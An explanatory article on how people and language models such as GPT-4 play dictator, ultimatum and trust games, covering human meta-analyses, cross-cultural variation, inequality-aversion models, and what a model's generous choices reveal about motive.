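# Ultimatum, dictator and trust games played by language models and by people

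## The three games and how people play them

The dictator game, the ultimatum game and the trust game are short experiments in which two people, normally strangers, divide a sum of money. Economists have used such games since the early 1980s to measure fairness, altruism, trust and reciprocity. They use the players' choices to infer social preferences, which are preferences about what other people receive. The term implies nothing about the chooser's inner state. Since 2022 researchers have given the same games to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models often share as much as people do, and sometimes more.

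When a language model shares in these games, the reason is not obvious. Something inside the model might track the other player's welfare. Human writing, which includes many accounts of these experiments, might make an even split the likely answer. Or the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant might have left it with generous habits. To judge between these explanations, one needs to know the rules of the games, how people play them, and roughly what a purely selfish player would do.

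### The rules, and what a selfish player would do

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with a second player, who has no say. If the dictator has $10 and gives $3, she keeps $7 and the game ends. A dictator who cares only about her own money gives nothing, so Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, treat the amount given as a measure of how far the dictator departs from self-interest.

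The ultimatum game gives the second player a veto. A proposer offers a split of the $10, say $7 for himself and $3 for the responder. If the responder accepts, they receive those amounts; if she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, since a cent is better than nothing. A selfish proposer foresees this and offers one cent. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last move back to the first, backward induction. The responder's strategy can be described by her acceptance threshold, the smallest offer she accepts, which is one cent if she is selfish.

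In the trust game, an investor starts with, say, $10 and sends $5 of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the transfer to $15, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If he returns $7, the investor ends with $12 and the trustee with $8, so both are better off than if the investor had sent nothing. But the trustee doesn't have to return anything. A selfish trustee would keep the $15, so a selfish investor who expects this keeps her $10. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, trace this version, with the $10 and the tripling, to Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, who called it the investment game. They point out that selfish players do badly in it, because they miss out on the extra $20 they could have shared if the investor had sent everything.

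The games are most useful together. A proposer who offers $4 in the ultimatum game may want to be fair, or may only fear that the responder will reject $1. People still give money in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer and the giver has no such fear.

### The averages

The usual figure for how much dictators give, about 28% of their money on average, comes from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study of dictator games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses it as the human baseline for language models. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed Engel's data in 2014 and, according to the replication record in FORRT's *Dictator games*, found his results robust with one exception. Engel had reported that letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it, as some experiments do, made no significant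 difference, but the reanalysis found that it made a large one.

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Güth and colleagues had already found this typical pattern in the first ultimatum game experiment, in 1982. Proposers with 4 to 10 German marks to divide offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

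People seem to be generous even when the sums are large. The median stake in the pooled studies was $10, but some experiments used very large amounts by local standards. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that going from the smallest stake in their data to the largest, which was 17.6% of a country's yearly income per head, lowers the share offered by less than six percentage points. Responders reject less often when more money is at stake, but the stake has to grow by 48% to lower the rejection rate as much as one extra percentage point in the share offered does. This suggests that responders care a lot about their share and not only about the amount.

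How the experimenter asks the question matters more. In some studies, the responder states the lowest amount she would accept before she sees any offer, which economists call the strategy method. Rejection rates in those studies are about 13 percentage points higher than in studies where she responds to one actual offer. The 16% rejection rate is therefore an average over two procedures that produce rather different rates.

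Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. According to *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024), they found that, on average, investors sent 50% of their money and trustees returned 37% of the amount available to them. When the experimenter triples the transfer, the investor breaks even if the trustee returns one third of the tripled amount. If "available" means the tripled transfer alone, an investor who sends $5 gets back 37% of $15, or $5.55, a gain of 55 cents. Some experiments also give the trustee a starting sum and count it as available, and in those the same percentage is a much better return for the investor.

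### Several peaks

Few people behave like the average. Oosterbeek and colleagues call averages a crude summary of ultimatum data and regret that most papers leave out the spread of offers. Kovacs and colleagues report the spread for the dictator and trust games, from 7,236 people in samples representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant had 10 units of money, worth $10 in the American sample, and knew that one randomly drawn task would be paid out.

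As investors in the trust game, 40% of these people sent exactly half, 28% sent everything, and only 5% sent nothing. The average of 60% falls between the two peaks. The trustees' choices also had two peaks. When an investor sent 5 units, the trustee received 15 and held 25 in total, including his own 10. Many trustees then returned 5, which gave the investor back the amount she had sent, and many returned 10, which left both players with 15.

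In the dictator game, 51% of participants gave half, 9% gave nothing and 8% gave away the whole sum. The average gift was 43%, far above Engel's 28%. Part of the gap probably comes from who was playing, since university students supplied most of the older data. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues noted in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) that students most often give nothing, with an even split the second most common choice. Part may also come from the set-up, because the participants in the six countries played the dictator game only after a trust game and a group game about contributing to a joint project. The human average depends on which people are measured, so a language model that gives 40% is generous compared with Engel's average but close to the average in the six countries.

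### Differences between societies

Henrich and colleagues wanted to know whether people outside universities and rich countries play in the same way. Twelve field researchers took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers in 12 countries, with stakes worth a day or two's wages. They tested whether people understood the game and left out those who did not. In no society did people play as selfish players would. But the average offer ran from 26% to 58%, where industrial societies cluster around 44%, and responders differed even more than proposers. Some of the groups:

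| Society | Average offer | Most common offers | Offers rejected | Rejected among offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 15% and 25% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza (small camp), Tanzania | 27% | 20% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 50%, 30% and 25% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
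| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 50% and 40% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 8 |

The counts in the last column are too small to give any single cell much weight, but the groups clearly differ. In industrial societies, responders reject offers below 20% about half the time. Among the Machiguenga, more than three quarters of offers were below 30%, and one responder in 21 refused. Aché responders rejected no offers, yet proposers still offered half. The Au and the Gnau rejected offers above 50% nearly as often as low ones.

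Henrich and colleagues attribute these patterns to daily life. They suggest that people facing an unfamiliar task look for a familiar situation it resembles and do what is proper there. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in debt to the giver, on terms the giver will set later, so refusing an over-generous offer makes sense. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for others to find and share. When Orma herders in Kenya played a game about contributing to a common pot, they immediately named it after the *harambee*, the local collection for schools and roads, and contributed generously.

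The researchers also ranked the societies by how much their livelihood depends on working together and by how much people buy and sell in markets. Together, the two rankings accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers, while sex, age and relative wealth accounted for none that they could detect. I would read the 68% as a strong hint rather than a measurement, because there were fewer than twenty groups and the researchers drew up the rankings themselves.

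Oosterbeek and colleagues find that responders in Asia reject more offers than those in the United States, but they find no significant difference in offers between the world's regions. Their regions are so broad, however, that they may hide differences within them. South America, for example, includes both the Machiguenga, who offer 26%, and the Aché, who offer 51%. Comparisons of single cities are also unreliable. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan in 1991, but Buchan and colleagues found the reverse in 1999.

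### A formula for disliking inequality

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 a simple way to write down inequality aversion, the willingness to give up money to reduce the difference between one's own payoff and another's. Economists still use it widely, and researchers have since fitted it to the choices of language models. For two players, the value that a player puts on an outcome is:

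**U = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)**

Alpha (α) measures how much a player minds having less than the other player, and beta (β) measures how much she minds having more. A selfish player has zero for both. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is below 1, since a player with a higher β would throw away money to reduce her lead.

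Take the dictator first. Let the sum be 1 and let her give a share s, up to one half. She keeps 1 − s, the recipient has s, and she is ahead by 1 − 2s. Then

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s.

Each dollar the dictator gives costs her one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so giving is worth it to her when 2β is greater than 1. If β is above 0.5, she gives until the split is even and stops there, because giving more would cost her money and also put her behind. If β is below 0.5, she gives nothing. If β is exactly 0.5, she is indifferent among all gifts from nothing to half. With $10 and β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 to her and an even split is worth 5, so she splits the money evenly. With β = 0.3, keeping everything is worth 7, so she keeps it all.

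Now the responder, who faces an offer of a share s below one half. If she accepts she has s and is behind by 1 − 2s, which is worth s − α(1 − 2s). If she rejects, both have nothing and the value is zero. So she accepts when s is at least α(1 − 2s), which rearranges to

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

The responder's acceptance threshold is zero when α is 0, one third when α is 1, and approaches one half as α grows. With α = 1 and $10 to split, an offer of $3 is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to her, so she rejects it, while an offer of $4 is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so she accepts. Conversely, someone who rejects an offer of 20% must have an α above one third.

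The formula is useful because it reduces a pattern of choices to two numbers for comparing people with each other or with a model. As a description of people, it has clear gaps. It predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, but 40% of the dictators whom Kovacs and colleagues observed chose something else, including the 8% who gave everything away. It also predicts that a trustee who holds more than the investor will return nothing or equalise, so it does not explain the peak at returning exactly what the investor sent. A responder with β below 1 should always accept more than half, yet the Au and the Gnau sometimes reject such offers. Economists also disagree about whether people give out of concern for the other person, to obey a norm, or to look good.

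### How a language model plays

Experimenters present the game to a language model as text. The prompt states the rules, gives the model its role and asks for a decision in a fixed form, such as a number of points to offer. It may also assign a persona, such as "a selfish decision maker". The model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and a program draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely continuation. At a temperature near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time. To get a distribution of answers, experimenters send the same prompt many times.

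Bin Tareaf's set-up is fairly typical of recent studies. He ran twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a single consumer graphics card with a sampling temperature of 0.7. Each call to a model returned one decision. The model could also explain its choice, but only the decision counted. Each run consisted of 50 separate one-shot games, and most models completed six runs of the standard version. Players in the ultimatum game split 100 points, and the human averages given above served as the target.

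The same model played proposer and responder, so if its proposers always offered half, there would be no data on how its responders treat low offers. Bin Tareaf therefore also gave the responders a fixed list of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games for each offer, and used the answers to find the acceptance threshold. This is close to the strategy method, which raises the rejection rate in people.

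A human distribution contains one choice from each of many people, whereas a model's distribution contains many draws from one model. The spread of those draws depends partly on the temperature the experimenter picked, and it is a poor measure of disagreement between individuals. Matching the human average is also weak evidence that a model plays as people do. A model that gave 28% every time would match Engel's figure, even though few human dictators give that share.

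The other difference is that most experiments with models pay nothing, and the points exist only in the prompt. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded studies with hypothetical stakes from their meta-analysis, so the 40% and 16% figures describe people who played for real money. Johnson and Mislin found that the amount people send in a trust game depends significantly on whether the experimenter pays all participants or a random few, and on whether the partner is real or simulated. A model that plays for points against a partner described in a prompt is therefore most comparable to people who play for hypothetical stakes against a simulated partner, and the standard averages mostly leave those people out.

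## What a generous choice shows about motive

Even when the dictator is a person, economists dispute whether giving $3 of her $10 to a stranger shows that she cares about the stranger. Much of the dispute is about small changes to the dictator game that greatly affect people's choices but shouldn't matter to a player who cares only about how much each person ends up with.

### Dictators who may also take

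In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) had students at the University of Maryland play four versions for real money. In the basic version, both players started with $5, and the dictator got another $5 and could give away any part of it. In two other versions, she could also take money from the recipient: $1 in one, and any amount up to $5 in the other. In the last version, both players first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity, and the dictator could then give or take up to $5.

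| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The formula for inequality aversion does not predict this. Suppose β, which measures how much a dictator dislikes being ahead, is 0.6. If she gives nothing, she has $10 and the recipient has $5, which is worth 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 7 to her. If she gives $2.50, both have $7.50, which is worth 7.5. If she takes $1, the result is worth 11 − 0.6 × 7 = 6.8. So she gives $2.50 whether or not she may take. A dictator with a β below 0.5 would take as much as she could, but she would have given nothing in the basic version. The share of givers should therefore be the same in the first three versions, but it fell from 71% to 10%.

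List thinks people infer from the available options which norm applies. In the basic version, giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do, and she would be doing it just after an experimenter handed her money and asked whether she wanted to share it. When she can also take money from the other player, giving nothing looks moderate. Nicholas Bardsley had found much the same before List, in an experiment published in 2008. His dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and the chance to take made them less willing to give.

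Still, List's dictators were not simply selfish. A selfish player would take $5 whenever she could, but when the money was earned, only 13 of the 47 dictators took anything, and 66% neither gave nor took. Those who took nothing may have been respecting what the recipient had worked for rather than showing concern for how she fared.

### Dictators who would rather not know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang kept the dictators' options the same but hid the consequences in one version of the game. Dictators chose between action A, which paid them $6, and action B, which paid them $5. In the open version, the recipient got $1 from A and $5 from B, and 74% of dictators chose B, giving up $1 so that a stranger could have $4 more.

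In the hidden version, the recipient's payoffs were either these or the reverse, which made A better for both players. The dictator could find out which by clicking a button for free, but about half did not. Among dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 37% chose B. A dictator who cares what the recipient gets has good reason to click, because she would learn whether giving up a dollar by choosing B would help the recipient. Kuang and colleagues conclude that many people are fair in the open version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

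Larson and Capra (2009), in their replication *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that having to click a button put people off finding out. They replaced the button with two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. They paid in cash and used a double-blind procedure, so not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. The fair choice fell from 78% in the open version to 22% in the hidden one. With only 27 dictators across all versions, the exact figures mean little, but the direction matches the original study. Larger samples give a smaller effect. Simply Psychology's *Choosing Not to Know May Undermine Altruism* summarises a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which nearly 40% of participants avoided the information, and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points.

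Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45% of dictators stayed ignorant of the recipient's payoffs when they had to click to find out, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. This looks like embarrassment about openly choosing ignorance, but inertia could also explain it.

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested how much of dictators' avoidance of information about the other person's payoff comes from a wish to protect their own image. They added a condition in which the dictator's own payoff went to another participant, so she had no selfishness to hide. Many people still chose not to find out. Across four studies with 4,626 participants, image concerns explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. The rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion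 or a dislike of weighing one person against another.

I think this corrects the original conclusion, but it doesn't show that people are altruistic. Most people who avoid the information aren't strategically protecting their reputations. But a person who won't click once to find out whether she is about to cost someone $4 isn't strongly moved by that person's welfare either. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, propose that three things may be involved when people exploit such situations: concern about their image, a belief that the fairness norm applies less when consequences are unclear, and the guilt they expect to feel. Guilt is the closest of these to a prosocial motive, meaning an internal state that makes a person's choices track another's welfare even when the wording, payoffs and setting change.

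Some people will pay to avoid a dictator game. In *What you don't know won't hurt me* (2006), Dana, Cain and Dawes let dictators leave a $10 game with $9. If they left, the recipient got nothing and never learned of the game. About a third left. Leaving makes little sense for a selfish dictator, who could stay and keep the full $10, or for a generous one, who could stay and share it. It makes sense mostly for someone who would have felt obliged to give and wanted to avoid that obligation.

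### Evidence for a motive in people

Experiments with real money and strict anonymity give mixed evidence about motive. In Larson and Capra's open version, most dictators gave up a dollar in cash although nobody could trace the choice to them. Concern for reputation does not easily explain this, though they might still have wanted to think well of themselves. But when Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had dictators earn the money in a quiz and made the choices double-blind, between 92% and 97% gave nothing.

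The two results may not conflict. Larson and Capra's dictators were dividing a windfall, and each dollar they gave up brought the recipient four, compared with one in an ordinary dictator game. If people care somewhat about others, they should give more readily when each dollar they give up brings the recipient more. The results roughly fit that pattern, although the experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

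Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003) looked for the motive more directly in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*. They scanned responders with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Unfair offers raised activity in the anterior insula, which is linked to emotion, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is linked to deliberate thought. The insula was more active when the responder went on to reject the offer, so rejections seem to involve something like anger or disgust and not only a calculation about shares.

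An emotional response to unfairness need not be a preference about outcomes. *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* reports brain scans of fifteen people playing a variant of the ultimatum game in which a responder who refuses loses her own share while the proposer keeps his. If he offers her $2 of $10, she ends up $6 behind him if she accepts and $8 behind if she refuses, so an inequality-averse responder would always accept. The participants refused about 45% of unfair offers, and the right anterior insula was active when they did. The researchers attributed the refusals to emotion rather than to a social preference.

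Brain scans show only that activity in a region goes together with a choice. To test whether the region affects the choice, researchers have to disrupt it or study people with damage to it from illness or injury. Knoch and colleagues (2006) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of responders, who then accepted unfair offers more often but still judged them to be unfair. Knowing a norm therefore seems separable from giving up money to act on it. This matters for language models because a model can easily state a norm that it may not act on.

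Research on brain damage has focused most on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Messimeris and colleagues report in their review that patients with damage there give less to strangers in the dictator game, even to strangers who are suffering, and return less to the investor when they play the trustee in the trust game. This is probably the best evidence in people that giving depends on a mechanism that values what others get, because the same region also helps people value their own rewards.

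The results for rejections conflict. Early studies found that these patients reject more unfair offers than healthy people do. A later study found this only when the money was an abstract amount to be paid later, and not when the cash was in front of them. A recent study found that they accept more unfair offers. Most such studies have about ten patients or fewer, and the extent and side of the damage vary, so their disagreement isn't surprising.

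Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) scanned people's brains while money went from their accounts to a food bank. Reward-related regions responded even when the transfer was compulsory and the person could take no credit. People with a stronger response to the charity's gains also gave more when they had a choice. The response was greater when the gift was voluntary, so concern for the food bank and pleasure in the act of giving both seem to play a part.

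People, then, probably do have prosocial motives, but weaker and more dependent on circumstances than the giving in a standard dictator game suggests.

### What has a counterpart in a language model

The behavioural experiments are easy to run on language models. An experimenter can give a model the option of taking from the recipient, or hide the recipient's payoff and let the model ask to see it.

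Payment and anonymity don't transfer well from experiments with people to experiments with models. A model has no evident use for money, so it may give up nothing it values when it gives away 50 points. A prompt can promise that nobody will see the choice, but to the model that promise is only more text, whereas Larson and Capra's participants could see that they were dropping an unmarked envelope into a box. A model may also have learned to answer as though someone were watching, because assistant training often uses human ratings of the model's answers.

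Researchers can study language models in ways fairly close to the brain studies. They can record a model's internal activity as it answers, as a scanner does with a brain. They can also change that activity to see whether the choice changes, as Knoch and colleagues did with magnetic pulses, and repeat the same decision with and without the change as often as they like. But they lack the background knowledge that neuroscientists had. Neuroscientists knew the insula from work on disgust and bodily feeling before they saw it in the ultimatum game, whereas researchers usually label a pattern inside a model based on the prompts they used to find it.

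### Four explanations of a model's generous answer

A model that gives 50 points out of 100 may have a prosocial motive in the sense above. Or it may be reproducing the answer that human text makes likely, whatever the payoffs, either by repeating published results that its training text probably contained or by answering as a typical respondent would. It may also be acting on a habit from assistant training, such as being agreeable to whoever appears in the prompt. Or it may tend to answer 50 to any question about 100 points.

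These explanations lead one to expect different things when an experimenter changes the game:

| Explanation | New wording, same payoffs | New payoffs | New partner | New multiplier on the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial motive | Little change | Follows what the gift does for the other player | More for a partner in need, nothing for one who cannot benefit | Gift changes with the multiplier |
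| Reproduction of published results | Pattern breaks once the game is hard to recognise | Familiar share | Changes only as in well-known studies | Familiar share |
| Reproduction of a typical respondent | Changes as people's answers do | Human answer to the nearest familiar case | Changes as people's answers do | Little change |
| Assistant habit | More if the prompt mentions help or fairness, less with a selfish persona | Generous at almost any price | Generous to everyone | Little change |
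| Round number | Same number unless the scale changes | No change | No change | No change |

The amount a dictator gives can depend on the multiplier. Suppose the dictator with β = 0.6 now has $10 and the recipient starts with nothing. In the ordinary game she gives $5. If the experimenter triples every gift, each dollar she gives narrows the gap by $4, and she gives only $2.50, which leaves both players with $7.50. If the recipient receives only 10 cents per dollar, each dollar narrows the gap by $1.10. That is worth 66 cents to her and costs her a dollar, so she gives nothing.

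A dictator who wants the two players' total to be as large as possible would give all $10 when gifts triple and nothing when they shrink. The two dictators would therefore give different amounts when gifts triple, though both have prosocial motives. Neither would give $5 in all three games, so a model that does is probably reproducing a familiar answer or following a habit. Changed-payoff tests use this reasoning by altering a known game so that the familiar human answer no longer pays best.

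A model that gives away 50 of 100 points may be choosing an even split or just a round number. With 130 points, an even split is 65, so a model that still gives 50 is more likely responding to the number than to the recipient.

A model can also fail such a test because it can't do the arithmetic. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, first checked whether nine models could work out both players' earnings in an ultimatum game, and only six passed. The nine were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 2.1. All are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so arithmetic of this kind is unlikely to explain a failure by one of those newer models.

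Among the models that passed, Ross and colleagues generally found a higher β (aversion to being ahead) and a lower α (aversion to being behind) than in people. These models therefore made good offers and also accepted bad ones, although one version of Llama 2 rejected everything. People typically reject low offers more often. The models' combination looks more like the behavior of an accommodating assistant, although it would also fit a motive that puts the other player's welfare well above the model's own points.

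A model that gives much more than the human average could still be reproducing human behavior, because it may overestimate how much a typical person gives. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave GPT-4 the instructions of 94 standard dictator experiments and asked it to predict how 1,000 people would choose. It predicted an average gift of 42.4%, while the real participants had given 30.6%. It also predicted that 21.6% of people would give everything away, but only 8.5% did.

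Capraro and colleagues suggest that the optimism comes from either the training text or assistant training, but they can't tell which. In their tests, GPT-4 also predicted that adding an option to take would lower the share of givers from 77.4% in the standard game to 55.5%. The direction is right, but List found a much larger drop. So if a model gives less when it may also take, as people do, this may only reflect what it has learned about how people behave in that game.

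The same paper describes six versions of a game in which the dictator gives everything or nothing. The payoffs were identical, and only the verb in the instructions changed. The altruistic option was chosen by 5% of people when the verb was "boost" and 29% when it was "steal". If a motive had to produce the same choice under every wording, many people would count as having no motive. A fairer test is how far a model's choices shift compared with people's under the same change, and whether the model's choices still follow the recipient's payoff within each wording.

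### Imitation and role play

The table treats a motive and reproduction as competing explanations because, as defined here, a motive responds to the payoffs, while reproduction means giving the likely answer whatever the payoffs are. But training a model to imitate human text doesn't rule out a prosocial motive, since people also learn norms partly by imitation. The Orma herders who recognised an economist's game as like a village collection for a school had presumably learned to contribute by growing up among people who did, which is no reason to think they don't care about the school.

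Something similar could happen in a language model. During its initial training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It can predict the result of a famous experiment by memorising it, but that doesn't help with a new story about a kind person with $40, two hungry neighbours and a broken stove. The model would predict the new story better if it represented who needs what, how much each gift would help, and what a kind person would do. If those representations also drive the model's choice when it plays the dictator itself, then imitation has produced a state that functions as a motive.

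The last step of this argument is weak, because a model also predicts what misers do, and for that it needs to represent the neighbours' needs just as accurately. It is possible to represent another's welfare without being moved by it. Responders in Knoch and colleagues' experiment similarly recognised that an offer was unfair and accepted it anyway. Evidence that another's welfare moves a model has to come from changing the internal state and checking whether the gift changes.

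In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. In their view, words like "wants" and "believes" describe the character and not the model behind it, so any motive for a generous choice would also be the character's. The model can continue a text in the voice of a saint or a swindler, and the conversation so far narrows down which characters fit. The paper illustrates this with twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object has not necessarily settled on one, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

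On this view, a selfish persona can change a model's gift because it changes the character the model plays, and repeated draws from one prompt can differ because several characters fit the prompt. Ross and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to play a teenager or a senior citizen shifted its attitude to gambles differently from asking it to advise one. Assistant training, on this account, makes a kind character the default more than it makes the model itself kind.

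I think the role-play view is right that a single generous answer shows very little about motive, but it is less clear that role-play rules out a motive. If a model plays the same generous character under unfamiliar wording, at unfavourable exchange rates and without being asked to be kind, and some internal state produces that consistency, then that state fits the definition of a prosocial motive, at least while the model stays in character. A character that disappears after a small change to the prompt would count against a motive, but how small the change must be is a matter of degree, as it is for List's dictators.

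## ChatGPT compared with 88,595 human players

Much of the later debate about language models in these games starts from *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, in which Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared two OpenAI models with 88,595 people who had played the same games. They concluded that GPT-4's behavior was statistically indistinguishable from that of a randomly chosen person, and that where the models did differ from people, they tended to be more altruistic and cooperative. The data support the second conclusion better than the first, and neither explains why the models share.

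### The players

The two models were the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. According to the preprint *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), each model played each role in 30 separate sessions, at a temperature of 1 and with the standard instruction that it was a helpful assistant. As dictator, it had to name one amount out of $100 to give to the other player. The money was fictitious.

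The human players used MobLab, a platform for running economics games in class. Most were college or high school students, and 57% of the sessions took place in the United States. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, use much the same data and note that many of these players earned nothing for their choices. In that respect they are a fairer comparison for a model, which is also unpaid, than the paid participants used for the standard human averages. The 2026 paper discloses that MobLab's chief executive and two part-owners are among its authors. The same three people co-wrote the ChatGPT study.

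### What the models chose

The averages for the trust game in this table follow from the payoffs that Mei and colleagues report.

| Role | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: gift out of $100 | $26 on average | $35 on average | $50 every time |
| Proposer: offer out of $100 | $50 most often | $45 on average | $50 every time |
| Responder: lowest acceptable offer | Close to $50 most often | $33 on average | Mostly $1 or $50 |
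| Investor: amount sent out of $100 | $44 on average | $36 on average | $46 on average |
| Trustee: amount returned out of $150 | $59 on average | $113 on average | $89 on average |

Both models gave more than the human players in the dictator game. Many people kept everything, which neither model ever did. However, only GPT-4 gave more than the six-country average of 43%.

GPT-3.5's average gift rose from $35 to $46 when the prompt asked for an explanation, and to $42 when the prompt mentioned a game host who handed over the money. GPT-4 gave $50 in both cases, and also when the prompt gave it an occupation such as mathematician or journalist. This stability could come from a preference for equal splits or from a fixed answer to a familiar question about $100.

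As proposer, GPT-3.5 offered about $10 more than it gave as dictator, much as people offer more when the other player can refuse. GPT-4 offered $50 again. It is hard to infer a motive from that offer, because it was also about the most profitable one. About 92% of the human responders would have accepted $50, so GPT-4 earned $46 on average, while human proposers earned $34.

Responders had to state the smallest offer they would accept. GPT-3.5's most common answer was $30, while GPT-4's answers peaked at $1, its most common answer, and at $50. In the formula for inequality aversion, a minimum of $1 implies an α (dislike of being behind) of about 0.01 and a minimum of $50 implies an infinite one, so no single α describes both peaks. They look more like two stock answers, one from the textbook account of a selfish responder and the other from the norm of equal shares.

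The prompt could change which threshold GPT-4 chose. When told to act as a mathematician, it named $1 in most sessions. As a legislator, it mostly named $50, although that shift was not statistically significant. Its threshold also rose when the prompt mentioned the proposer's gender, whichever gender that was.

Even the $1 answer could come from either selfishness or altruism. Accepting an offer leaves both players richer than rejecting it, so a responder who cares only about the proposer would also accept $1.

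In the trust game, GPT-4 usually sent $50 and never more. People more often chose extreme amounts, and one group sent everything. The payoffs indicate that GPT-4 invested more than people, but they don't support a caption in the preprint that describes both models as doing so.

The models were most generous as the trustee, whom the paper calls the banker. Suppose the investor sends $50 and keeps $50, so the trustee receives $150. GPT-4 mostly followed one of two rules. One was to return the original $50 plus half of the $100 profit, which leaves the investor with $150 and the trustee with $50. The other was to return half of the $150, which leaves them with $125 and $75.

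Returning $50 would have left the two players with equal amounts, and the human average of $59 was close to that. GPT-4 apparently divided the money it had received by a rule that sounds fair, without counting what the investor had kept. Inequality aversion does not predict returning more than $50, because each extra dollar leaves the trustee with less money and puts it further behind the investor. When the investor had sent all $100, GPT-4's most common choice was to return half of the $300, and this was the only case in which its usual rule left the players equal.

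Mei and colleagues also ran three games besides the ultimatum, dictator and trust games. In one, the bomb risk game, a player opens up to 100 boxes and earns a point for each, but loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. Both models most often opened 50, which gives the highest expected score. In another, the public goods game, four players each decide how much of $20 to put into a common pot, and every player then receives half of the pot. Both models most often put in half their money.

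GPT-4's most common choice was half of the available range in the dictator game, as proposer in the ultimatum game, as investor in the trust game, in the public goods game and in the bomb risk game. A tendency to choose the midpoint would explain all five results, including the one in the bomb risk game, which has no other player to treat fairly.

It would not explain the results in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round in 92% of sessions, compared with 45% of people. If its partner defected, GPT-4 defected in the next round, but it usually went back to cooperating even if the partner kept defecting.

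### The "Turing test"

Mei and colleagues used choices in games to adapt Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. They randomly drew one of the model's choices and one person's choice in the same role. The choice that was more common among all the people counted as more likely to be human, and equally common choices counted as a tie. They repeated this 10,000 times, and as a benchmark they also compared pairs of people.

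| Role | GPT-4's choice more common | Equally common | GPT-4's choice less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 46% | 21% | 34% |
| Proposer | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Responder | 39% | 19% | 43% |
| Investor | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| Trustee | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| All eight roles, average | 45% | 24% | 31% |
| One person against another, average | 40% | 21% | 40% |

By this measure GPT-4 did slightly better than a real person. GPT-3.5 did worse, losing 45% of comparisons and winning 30%.

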